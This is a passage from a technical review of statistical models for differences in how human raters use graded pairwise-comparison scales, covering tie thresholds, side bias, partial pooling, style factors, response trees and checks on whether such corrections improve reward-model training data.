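The next step gives each rater r their own t and m. An algorithm that searches freely could try a negative t or an m below t, so the model uses two unrestricted numbers, u and v:

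- t_r = e^(u_r)
- m_r = t_r + e^(v_r)

For any values of u and v, t is positive and m is larger than t. Afsharrad and colleagues use the same approach for their shared thresholds. The moderate rater has u = −0.92 and v = 0.10, the extreme rater has u = −2.30 and v = −0.69, and the tie-prone rater has u = 0 and v = 0.41.

Raters may also favour one side. The model adds a side bias b_r to the perceived difference when A is on the left and subtracts it when A is on the right. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) uses such a term for home advantage in sport and shows that it moves both edges of the tie band by the same amount. If t = 0.4 and the bias is 0.3 towards A, the rater reports a tie when the perceived difference before bias is between −0.7 and 0.1.

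The last individual parameter is consistency, k_r, which is the ratio c/s from the section on scale habits and strong feelings. It combines strength of feeling and noise, which the labels can't separate. With thresholds and side bias measured in units of d, the probability that a rater's label falls below a threshold h is:

- σ(k_r(h − d − b_r·p)), where p is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right

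As before, the probability of each label is the difference between two such values.

Some models of human feedback let only consistency vary between raters. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical review of the field, call this approach common and note that it reduces all differences between raters to one number. Such a model can also attribute a difference in how raters use the scale to a difference in skill. The tie-prone rater reports a tie on 46% of equal pairs. If the model uses the moderate rater's t of 0.4 for this rater, it can match that rate only with k = 2.5. It would then predict that the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time at d = 1, when the true figure is 73%.

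Finally, the model assumes that each rater's u, v, b and ln k come from a shared normal distribution, whose averages, spreads and correlations the analyst estimates from everyone's labels. If raters with wide tie bands also tend to have a high m, for example, a rater's ties help to estimate their m even when they have given few "much better" labels.

### Fixing the scale and the origin

Several sets of parameter values can give exactly the same probabilities, so the analyst has to fix some of them:

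- **Scale.** Doubling every d, t, m and b while halving every k changes nothing. Setting the average of ln k to zero fixes the unit.
- **Origin of the scores.** Since comparisons reveal only the differences between answers' scores, the analyst can make the scores for each prompt add up to zero.
- **Zero point of each rater's scale.** Moving all four of a rater's thresholds by the same amount has the same effect as a side bias. The model can have symmetric thresholds and a side bias, or four free thresholds and no side bias, but not four free thresholds and a side bias.
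- **Average side bias.** If each pair has its own d and A is always on the left, a bias that all raters share looks like a real advantage for A. The analyst has to swap the positions for some raters or assume that the average bias is zero.

A group distribution can hide a missing constraint. The software will still produce an answer, but one that depends on the prior rather than the data.

### Partial pooling

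Drawing raters from a group distribution leads to partial pooling, which combines each rater's own data with the group's. Tie rates show how it works. Suppose a rater reports ties on 30% of pairs, while the group reports them on 12% of similar pairs. If the rater has made n judgments and the prior is worth n₀ judgments, the estimate is:

- (n × rater's rate + n₀ × group's rate)/(n + n₀)

With a prior worth 20 judgments:

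- After 20 judgments: (6 + 2.4)/40 = 21%
- After 200 judgments: (60 + 2.4)/220 ≈ 28%

After 20 judgments, the estimate is halfway between the rater's own value and the group's, because a 30% tie rate means only six ties, and chance could easily have produced two or three of them. After 200 judgments, the group's value has little effect on the estimate.

The prior should carry less weight when raters differ more. If their true tie rates have a mean of p and a standard deviation of v, the prior should count as much as n₀ = p(1 − p)/v² − 1 judgments. With a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, n₀ is about 20. With a standard deviation of 14 points, n₀ is only about 4, and a rater with 6 ties in 20 judgments would have an estimated tie rate of 27%. The analyst can estimate v by subtracting the variance expected by chance from the variance of the observed rates, then taking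 the square root.

The full model pools u and v rather than tie rates, and it accounts for how close in quality the two items in each rater's pairs were. When the two items are equally good and the noise scale is 1, tie rates of 12%, 21% and 30% correspond to tie-band edges of 0.24, 0.43 and 0.62.

*PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to reward models. It estimates a slope and an offset for each rater's use of the scale and pulls them towards the group's values. It argues that a reward model that ignores differences between raters fits an average rater who may not match any real one. A slope and an offset stretch or shift a rater's whole scale, so they can't widen the tie band without also moving the threshold for "much better".

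Pooling can also distort the estimates when raters fall into distinct groups. If half the raters never report a tie and the other half report one 24% of the time, the overall rate is 12%, which matches no rater, and pooling pulls both halves towards it. If the analyst knows of such a division, such as between crowdworkers and experts or between people and language models, each group should have its own average.

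A panel of about five raters gives too little information about the group, so Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, advise against estimating a group distribution from it. They instead give each rater's parameters a separate prior and choose its spread in advance. This still pulls unusual estimates towards the centre, but the analyst decides how strongly.

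### Published versions

*Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments* (Böckenholt, 2001) presents a multilevel model for comparisons in which judges can prefer either option or be undecided. It is a probabilistic version of the semiorder, which the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1956. In a semiorder, a person prefers one option only if it is better by more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 and options worth 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the person is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. The threshold explains these seemingly inconsistent answers without any noise. Analysts can use the model to test different kinds of inconsistency separately.

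All these models are affected by a problem that Böckenholt and Dillon (1997) point out in *Modeling Within-Subject Dependencies in Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*. When a person compares the same option several times, the judgments aren't independent. Someone who especially likes one painting will favour it in every pair. A model that treats those labels as independent evidence will give overconfident estimates, and may attribute the extra "much better" labels to a low threshold.

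Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *iSplit LBI*, address this by giving each person their own scores for the options as well as their own tie threshold. One of their examples asks people which of two universities they would rather attend and includes an "I can't decide" button. The model works as follows:

- person's scores = shared scores + personal deviations
- person's tie threshold = shared threshold + personal deviation

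The labels then follow the three-category model from the first section, with logistic noise and with both d and t varying by rater.

The method assumes that most people are close to the consensus. It starts with everyone at the consensus, gradually allows deviations where they improve the fit, and stops where the model best predicts held-out data. It separates large deviations, which only a few people have, from small ones that anyone may have. People with large deviations count as "abnormal users", who may have unusual tastes or be trying to manipulate the results.

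This method is a questionable way to find scale habits. The penalty treats a person's score deviations and threshold deviation as one block, so someone with ordinary tastes and a very wide tie band can end up in the same category as a saboteur. An analyst should check which deviation is large before excluding anyone. The method also assumes that large deviations are rare. That may be reasonable for sabotage, but it is less so for thresholds, since questionnaire studies have found differences in scale use throughout the population.

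Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, let raters differ in another way. Their dataset, MENTAT, tests language models on decisions in mental healthcare. For 57 questions without a single right answer, eight experts rated each of five possible answers from 0 to 100. The researchers turned each expert's ratings into comparisons and modelled the probability that expert a prefers answer i to answer j as:

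- σ(γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_j))

Here β is an answer's score, α is a slope that does the same job as k, and γ is an offset. The offset adds the same amount in favour of whichever answer comes first in the formula, so it acts like a side bias. It can't represent a tie band, which favours neither answer, and the model is fitted without ties because equal ratings produce no comparison. Both points count against Lamparth and colleagues' suggestion that the two parameters can also capture a tendency to break ties. The model also ignores the size of the gap between ratings, so 70 and 69 count exactly as much as 100 and 0.

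The researchers kept the correction small because they believed that most differences between the experts reflected legitimate professional standards. They penalised offsets away from 0 and slopes away from 1, and limited slopes to between 0.5 and 2. They used the expert parameters only to estimate β. The final preference probabilities depend on β alone, except those for objectively wrong answers, which an expert afterwards set to zero.

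Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, provide the missing strength thresholds. They apply to ratings of single items, such as exam performances. The original version, from 1989, gives each rater a severity and assumes all raters are equally consistent. Later versions let consistency vary and give each rater their own steps, which are the points where two neighbouring scores are equally likely. To adapt such a model to comparisons, an analyst would replace performance quality with d and make the steps symmetric around zero. Severity, which moves all of a rater's steps together, would become the side bias.

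Mignemi and colleagues extend these models so that a rater can also react differently to particular items, and their dynamic version accounts for the order of the ratings. It estimates how the previous item affects each rater, who might be stricter after seeing something good, and how raters' general ability to distinguish between items changes as they go on. In a study where 100 people each smelled ten odours, this ability was 0.86 times its average level for the first odour and peaked at about 1.10 times near the end. Some raters seemed to react strongly to the previous odour, but the 95% intervals for these effects included zero.

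Most of the improvement came from adding terms for each rater's reaction to each odour and for how each odour did on each scale. These terms reduced the score on a measure of predictive accuracy, where lower is better, from 11,159 to 9,660. Adding the order effects reduced it only to 9,646. An analyst who gives everyone the same d therefore risks mistaking real differences in taste for differences in thresholds. Mignemi and colleagues could estimate individual reactions because each person rated every odour on four scales. In graded comparisons, each rater usually gives a pair only one label, so an analyst can't distinguish a personal reaction from noise. Asking for labels on several criteria, as in PPAINT, would help.

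The same paper analyses an exam in which five experts scored 30 dental students on 30 items. The most discerning rater's scores tracked differences between students about twice as closely as the least discerning rater's. Two raters hardly used the second and fourth of the four scores on an item about whether the student had asked for necessary information about the patient's diseases. One of them used the scale more evenly for the exam's overall rating, further evidence that a rater's thresholds can depend on what is being rated.

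| Model | Judgments | What differs by rater | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böckenholt | A, tie or B | Judges vary around a group pattern | Strength |
| Xu and colleagues | A, tie or B | Scores of the options, tie band | Strength, consistency, side bias |
| Lamparth and colleagues | A or B, taken from ratings | Offset and slope | Ties, strength |
| Mignemi and colleagues | Ratings of single items | Severity, steps, consistency, effect of the previous item | Comparisons between two options |

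None of the four includes both a personal tie band and a personal threshold for "much better" in graded comparisons, so an analyst who wants both would have to combine parts of them.

### Style factors

Questionnaire researchers usually describe the same differences with style factors, which raise or lower the probability of particular categories. In the tutorial by Meiser and colleagues, each category has a score that depends on the person's attitude, and its probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all categories. On a six-point scale, an extreme style factor adds the same amount to the scores of categories 1 and 6, and a midpoint factor does the same for categories 3 and 4.

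For a five-point comparison, let E be a rater's extreme factor and M their midpoint factor. If t and m are the group's thresholds, the scores are:

- A much better: 2d − t − m + E
- A slightly better: d − t
- Tie: M
- B slightly better: −d − t
- B much better: −2d − t − m + E

In effect, these factors shift the thresholds. A tie and "A slightly better" are equally likely when d = t + M, and "A slightly better" and "A much better" are equally likely when d = m − E. A higher M widens the tie band, and a higher E lowers the threshold for "much better". The moderate rater's thresholds are 0.4 and 1.5. Setting M = −0.3 and E = 0.9 shifts them to the extreme rater's 0.1 and 0.6, and setting M = 0.6 and E = −1.0 shifts them to the tie-prone rater's 1.0 and 2.5.

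The two kinds of model define a threshold differently, so an analyst can't copy the numbers from one to the other. When two answers are equally good, a rater with thresholds of 0.4 and 1.5 reports a tie 38% of the time in this model and 20% in the first section's model. With style factors, the threshold for "much better" can also fall below the edge of the tie band. "Slightly better" is then never the most likely label, which suits a rater who rarely uses it.

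Meiser and colleagues fitted both factors to 477 people's answers to eight six-point questions about how well they monitor their own thinking. The model fitted better with the factors, and the extreme factor had the larger effect. As expected, it moved the estimates towards the average for people who favoured the ends of the scale and away from the average for people who favoured the middle. The researchers assumed that a person's style affects every question equally, though their method allows the effect to vary. In comparisons, the equivalent assumption is that a rater uses the same thresholds for coding questions as for creative writing.

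### Response trees

A response tree divides each label into a series of simpler decisions. The tree that Meiser and colleagues use for six-point questions separates agreement from disagreement, then moderate answers from the rest, and then extreme answers from the remainder. A tree for graded comparisons could ask whether the rater reports a tie, which side they favour, and how strongly. Each label then becomes up to three yes-or-no answers:

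| Label | Tie? | Favours A? | Much better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | No | Yes | Yes |
| A slightly better | No | Yes | No |
| Tie | Yes | – | – |
| B slightly better | No | No | No |
| B much better | No | No | Yes |

The dashes are missing values, because a rater who reports a tie never reaches the later questions. The order only organises the labels, and raters need not make the decisions one after another.

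The probability of a tie should be highest when d is near zero and fall in both directions. A model that Davidson proposed in 1970 has this property. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that it works like a gate, which first separates ties from preferences and then applies the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the preferences. If w_r is a rater's tendency to report ties, the three steps could be:

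- P(tie) = w_r/(w_r + e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))
- P(A, if not a tie) = σ(d)
- P(much better, if A) = σ(g·d + q_r), and P(much better, if B) = σ(−g·d + q_r)

Here q_r is the rater's tendency to use the strong label, and g is the effect of the latent difference on strength. The second step can include side bias and consistency as before. Suppose d = 1, w = 0.5, g = 0.7 and q = −0.3. The probability of a tie is 0.18, and the probability of "A much better" is 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.60, or 0.36.

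In many earlier trees, style alone determines the last step, so strong opinions can look like an extreme style. Meiser and colleagues let the attitude affect every step. In their data, for one of the two traits, the attitude's average effect was 2.96 on whether people agreed, 2.02 on whether they gave a moderate answer and 1.32 on whether they gave an extreme one. The attitude therefore still mattered at the last step, though less than at the first. They caution that other features of the questions could produce a similar decline.

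The choice between style factors and a tree made almost no difference for their data. The two models' estimates of people's traits correlated at 0.99 or higher, and the estimates of style correlated at 0.96 and 0.99.

In comparisons, the choice could matter more because the two approaches treat ties differently. In the threshold model, the tie-prone rater favours A in 81% of labels that aren't ties, but would pick A only 73% of the time if ties weren't allowed. In the tree, both figures are 73%, because whether the rater reports a tie doesn't depend on which side they favour. An analyst could test which model is more accurate by removing the tie option for a random half of the pairs and comparing the results.

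### Linking the raters

All these models need a connected design, in which shared material or shared raters link all the raters. Suppose one panel judges only landscapes and another only portraits. Doubling the second panel's latent differences, thresholds and side biases while halving its consistency leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels whether the two panels use the scale alike. PPAINT has separate panels like these. Using a common group distribution would give an answer, but only by assuming that the panels are alike on average.

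The two datasets that Mignemi and colleagues analysed provide the link in different ways. In the odour study, people smelled different sets of odours, but every set included the same two anchors. In the dental exam, two experts scored all 30 students, and the other three each scored a different ten. The two who scored everyone connect the other three, who had no students in common.

The shared pairs that link the panels should also include some with clear differences, because pairs of near-identical items provide no information about a rater's consistency. If only a few raters judge the shared pairs, comparisons between panels will be much less certain than comparisons within them.

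### Empty categories and short records

Some raters never use one of the labels. Without pooling, the best-fitting values are t = 0 and u = minus infinity for a rater who never reports a tie, and m = infinity for a rater who never says "much better". Pooling keeps u and m finite. In the earlier example, a rater with no ties in 20 judgments has an estimated tie rate of 6%, which falls to about 1% if there are still none after 200.

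Software can handle empty categories in unexpected ways. When nobody chose the lowest category on one of the questions that Meiser and colleagues analysed, their program treated the second category as the lowest and estimated one threshold fewer, so they had to change the style weights for that question by hand. In the tree, the corresponding yes-or-no item had the same value for everyone, and they removed it. An analyst who fits a separate model to each rater should check that an unused "tie" category hasn't shifted the meaning of the other labels.

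An analyst can't reliably estimate many parameters for a rater who has judged few pairs. If the moderate rater judges 20 equal pairs, the standard error of u is about 0.46. The tie-prone rater's u is only 0.92 higher, so 20 pairs are barely enough to tell the two apart. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.21. These figures assume that the analyst knows the pairs are equal and the noise scale is 1, so real data will be less informative.

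It therefore makes sense to add parameters in order of how well the data support them. For raters with a few dozen labels, an analyst might estimate t and m with strong pooling, set k to 1, and set b to the group average. Consistency should come last because estimating it takes many repeat pairs. For a rater with a handful of labels, the group's thresholds are about as good as any estimate.

### Training with a reward model

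An analyst can't estimate a separate d for each pair when there are thousands of prompts and often only one label per pair. A neural reward model avoids this problem by predicting d from the text, so what it learns from one pair can improve its predictions for others. It also allows comparisons between raters who have no pairs in common, provided its predictions are equally accurate for the material each of them judged.

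Let g be the reward model's score for answer A minus its score for answer B. Training would minimise the sum of three parts:

- −log P(label), using g as the latent difference and the thresholds of the rater who gave the label
- a penalty on the size of the group's thresholds
- a penalty on each rater's deviation from the group, such as (u_r − average u)²/(2v²), where v is the spread of u between raters

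The first two parts follow the method of Afsharrad and colleagues. The third part adds partial pooling, which should pull each rater's thresholds towards the group's and not towards zero, because shrinking every rater's thresholds would make them all look like extreme raters. The analyst should choose v by how well the model predicts held-out labels. Training v on this same loss would make it as large as possible and remove the pooling.

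A simpler option is to train the reward model with shared thresholds, freeze it, and then estimate each rater's thresholds from its scores. This works reasonably well if raters receive pairs at random. But if an extreme rater labelled most of the medical questions, the frozen model will have learned score gaps that are too large on those questions, and the rater's thresholds will look more ordinary than they are. Training the model and the thresholds together can correct this only if other raters also labelled some medical questions.

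Afsharrad and colleagues compared joint training with fitting thresholds to frozen models, but those models had been trained with older methods. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much an analyst would lose by freezing a model that had already learned shared thresholds. Testing thresholds for individual raters requires data that identifies the raters, so MultiPref would be a better choice than HelpSteer2.

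After training, the developer can discard the rater parameters and keep only the reward model, much as Lamparth and colleagues keep only β. The model then scores new answers without assuming a particular rater.

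## Testing whether a correction helped

Threshold models, style factors and response trees can give different results from the same labels. An analyst needs to know which result is closest to the truth, and whether any of them improves on the uncorrected labels. Comparing how well the models predict the labels isn't enough, because a model can predict labels better just by fitting raters' habits, without estimating the gaps between options any more accurately.

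### Why better fit isn't enough

Suppose an analyst knows that the gap for a pair is d = 1 and predicts the extreme rater's labels with the moderate rater's thresholds. The model gives the labels that the extreme rater chooses a geometric mean probability of 24%. Using the extreme rater's own thresholds raises this to 31%.

A large error in the gap can have much less effect on prediction. In the earlier maximum-likelihood example, using the moderate rater's thresholds for the extreme rater's labels gave a gap of 1.59 instead of 1. When a moderate rater then judges the same pair, the average probability is 22% with the wrong gap and 23% with the right one. The analyst would need about 300 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

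Extra parameters can also improve the fit by absorbing something other than scale habits, such as a rater's unusual tastes.

### Recovering known gaps

Simulation is the best place to start, because the analyst sets the true gaps and can compare them with the estimates:

1. Choose gaps and rater thresholds that vary about as much as those in the real data seem to.
2. Simulate labels using the real assignment of raters to pairs, so that a rater with 30 real labels also has 30 simulated ones.
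3. Fit the model with and without the correction.
4. Compare both sets of estimated gaps with the true ones.

One simulation should give all raters the same thresholds, to check that the correction does no harm when there is nothing to correct. Another should generate the labels from a different model than the one the analyst fits, since nobody knows exactly how real raters choose labels.

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced a measure for the last step, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). Let u be an option's true value and û its learned value. For randomly drawn pairs of options X and X′:

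- PDC = the correlation between |u(X) − u(X′)| and |û(X) − û(X′)|

A PDC of 1 means the learned gap sizes rise in a straight line with the true ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling all the learned values doesn't change the PDC, which is sensible because the unit of d is arbitrary. The correlations reported for the ResponseRank simulations are PDCs.

The PDC also does not depend on which option is better. Kaufmann and colleagues started with perfect predictions for 1,000 simulated items. The PDC stayed at 1 when they reversed the direction of some gaps, but fell towards 0 as they shuffled the sizes of more gaps. An analyst should therefore also report how often the model picks the better option.

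The PDC can be high even when scores are somewhat distorted. For true gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the three raters' average scores are 0.37, 0.73, 1.30 and 1.85. The correlation between gaps and scores is 0.98, even though the largest gap is eight times the smallest and the largest score is only five times the smallest. The PDC also depends on which pairs are included. If one extreme rater's labels make every gap between medical answers 50% too large, the PDC among medical answers can still be 1. The analyst would have to include other topics in the same calculation to detect the error.

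Real datasets don't contain the true values that the PDC requires. As a substitute, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on all of a large dataset, then using that model's gaps to test models trained on small parts of the dataset. This works best for measuring how much a method can learn from limited data. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the direction of each preference, its gaps will also contain any error from dropping ties.

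### Predicting held-out labels

With real data, an analyst can hold back some of every rater's labels and test how well each model predicts them. If raters' thresholds differ, a per-rater model should do better on this test because it has already learned each rater's habits.

A harder test is to hold back all the labels from some raters. The model then has no data for estimating these raters' thresholds, so it has to use the group's. Any improvement must come from better estimates of the gaps or from a better description of how thresholds vary across the group. To isolate the effect of the gaps, the analyst can pair the gaps from the corrected and uncorrected models with the same group thresholds and see which set predicts the new raters' labels better.

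Another check is to shuffle the raters' names across the labels and refit the model. If the correction still improves predictions for new raters just as much, the improvement didn't come from accounting for individual raters' habits.

### Agreement on anchor pairs

If a correction works, different raters' labels should give closer estimates of an anchor's gap. For an anchor with d = 1, the estimates from the extreme and tie-prone raters' labels should both be close to 1 once the model uses each rater's own thresholds. With 100 judgments per rater, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. The analyst should estimate the thresholds from other pairs, because thresholds fitted to the anchors would make the raters agree more closely on the anchors than on new material.

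A correction that shrank every gap to zero would make all the raters agree perfectly, so agreement alone doesn't show that a correction helped. The analyst therefore needs anchors with different gaps to check that the correction still separates small gaps from large ones.

### Comparing gaps with other evidence

The strongest test uses evidence that was not used to fit the model, such as another rater's choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports a leave-one-rater-out audit of HelpSteer3. For each pair with at least three judgments, the researchers set aside each rater in turn. If the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, the researchers averaged their strength ratings, which run from 1 to 3, and checked whether the held-out rater preferred that answer too.

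| Average strength among the other raters | Held-out judgments | Held-out rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The gap was 4.20 points in a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 held-out judgments.

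The researchers conclude that strength labels carry relevant information, but warn that the audit doesn't show that the labels are evenly spaced or that they express calibrated confidence. The step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3, and a strength of 3 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of being right. The audit also can't distinguish a large gap from a smaller one that raters perceive with little noise. The 100% figures don't mean that everyone agreed on strong preferences, because the audit excluded cases where the remaining raters disagreed.

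The perfect agreement may also come from Nvidia's filtering of dissimilar judgments. If HelpSteer3, like HelpSteer2, limits the spread of a pair's judgments to two points, two judgments of 2 could never appear with a third of −1. The only possible disagreement would be two slight preferences one way and one the other, which belongs in the table's first row. Agreement would then rise with preference strength even if the two were unrelated in the original judgments. Repeating the audit on unfiltered judgments would show how much of the pattern comes from the filtering.

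The audit used raw strengths, so it didn't test a correction for raters' individual habits. An analyst could adapt it by estimating a corrected gap from the other raters' labels, then checking whether that gap predicts the held-out rater's choice better than the other raters' average raw strength does.

Other outside evidence could include the number of factual errors in each answer or the amount people would pay for the better one, as long as the method used to collect it doesn't share the raters' habit. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* used students' answers about one set of emotions to predict their answers about another. Correcting for response styles weakened all these relationships. The correction may have removed a habit that affected both sets of answers, or it may have removed information about real feelings. If a correction weakened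 the relationship between students' answers and their test scores, it would be more likely to have removed real information, because test scores don't depend on how students use a rating scale.

### When two corrections disagree

Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, tested what happens when an analyst corrects for extreme responding with the wrong model. They simulated four-point questionnaires for two groups with the same average attitude. In some conditions, the second group's average tendency to choose the end categories was one standard deviation higher or lower than the first group's. They generated answers from either a style-factor model or a response tree, then analysed them with both models and with one that ignored style.

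The table shows the estimated difference in attitudes between the groups, in standard deviations of the first group's attitudes. The true difference was zero. The second group had the more extreme style, most answers fell on one side of the scale, and the questionnaires had ten items.

| Model that generated the answers | Ignoring style | Style-factor correction | Tree correction |
|---|---|---|---|
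| Style factors | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Response tree | −0.34 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

Each correction worked when it matched the model that generated the answers. When it didn't match, the tree corrected too little and the style-factor model corrected too much, which reversed the sign of the error. Even a mismatched correction was better than none. When the simulated answers contained no response style, both corrections left the group averages almost unchanged.

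In the tree model, response style affects only whether someone chooses an end category after deciding whether to agree, while in the style-factor model it can also change the probability of agreeing. This difference matters most when answers lean to one side. When answers centred on the middle of the scale, the group averages were right under every model, but ignoring style could make the second group's attitudes look almost two and a half times as variable as they were.

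The choice of model can also change a conclusion about real people. In PISA 2012, students in Costa Rica and Malaysia answered nine questions about their work ethic in mathematics. When Schoenmakers and colleagues ignored style, Malaysian students scored 0.36 standard deviations lower than Costa Rican students. The difference was 0.15 with the tree model, and 0.03 with style factors, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers chose these countries to show that such a conflict is possible and do not claim that it is common.

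The tree fitted this dataset best, as a tree did in 80.5% of the PISA datasets that Schoenmakers and colleagues later analyzed. A style-factor model fitted best in the rest. Flexibility alone doesn't explain this result, because trees also fitted best in 74.5% to 81.3% of datasets when the models had the same number of parameters. But the questionnaires had no middle category, so the result may not hold for comparisons with ties. An analyst comparing groups of raters should fit both kinds of model and report the group difference under each.

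Ignoring style can also produce misleading results about individual questions. Jin and Chen (2019), in *MIMIC approach to assessing differential item functioning*, simulated tests for detecting questions that work differently in two groups. When the groups differed in extreme style and the test ignored it, the test flagged more sound questions and missed more faulty ones. The same could happen to an analyst who looks for pairs of chatbot answers on which crowdworkers and experts disagree.

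### Overcorrection

Correcting for a rater's habit of using strong labels can also remove real differences in feeling. Suppose a rater's average label strength is the sum of how strongly they feel and how freely they use strong labels, and that both vary equally between raters. The correction removes everything that the habit can predict. The table shows how closely the corrected scores would track raters' real strength of feeling.

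| Correlation between habit and feeling | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

In this example, the correction helps when the correlation is below 0.5 and does harm when it is above. If habits vary more than feelings do, the correction still helps at somewhat higher correlations. The calculation also assumes the analyst can measure the habit perfectly.

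Measures of response style often capture some of the real differences that the analyst wants to keep. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, the share of a person's answers at the ends of the scale correlated at 0.59 to 0.73 with emotional intelligence. Removing all the variation that this share predicts would remove 35% to 53% of the variation in the ability scores. The researchers instead adjusted the share for people's ability before using it as a measure of style.

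A model can indicate a response style where none exists. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, simulated answers that depended only on attitudes, then fitted an IRTree model in which style alone determined the choice of end categories. The estimated correlation between style and attitude was zero on average when attitudes were centred on the items, but 0.74 when attitudes were one standard deviation higher. Merhof and colleagues call this a mimicry effect because the style factor had captured part of the attitude.

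The model still ranked people well. Its attitude estimates correlated at 0.88 with the true values, compared with 0.91 for the model that had generated the answers. An analyst who checked only the ranking would have missed the false style. Forcing the correlation to zero didn't remove it, but letting attitudes affect the choice of end categories almost did. This is a reason to let the latent difference affect the choice of "much better", as the tree in the previous section does.

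Losing real differences in how strongly people feel matters to an analyst who wants to add up people's preferences or compare how much two groups care, but not to one who only wants to measure the gaps between options.

### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. The numbers of labels are rough guides, and the same number tells you more when the material is varied. *Measurement and control of bias in patient reported outcomes* cites evidence that estimating extreme response style from several questionnaires together identifies it more accurately and improves the estimates of what the questionnaires measure. For graded comparisons, each rater should judge some close pairs and some with a clear winner, with A better in some pairs and B in others.

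| Labels per rater | Overlap between raters | Ranking options | Estimating gaps | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | Little | Use direction only, and check the effect of dropping or splitting ties | Use shared thresholds, and only if raters received pairs at random | Collect overlap pairs first |
| Under 30 | Substantial | Use direction only, or average the labels if the same raters judged every pair | Use shared thresholds, or separate ones for known groups | Estimate each group's thresholds from the overlap pairs |
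| 30 to 200 | Little | Use direction, and add rankings within each rater if they beat shuffled strengths | Estimate t and m for each rater with strong pooling, if raters received pairs at random | Collect overlap pairs first |
| 30 to 200 | Substantial | As above, or use gaps from a per-rater model | Estimate t and m for each rater with strong pooling | Give each group its own average thresholds, and compare two style models |
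| Over 200 | Little | Use rankings within each rater | Estimate thresholds for each rater, but compare gaps only between linked raters | Collect overlap pairs first |
| Over 200 | Substantial | Use gaps from a per-rater model if they predict new raters' choices better | Estimate t, m and side bias, and add consistency if each rater has about 100 repeats | Compare two style models, and check the result against outside evidence |
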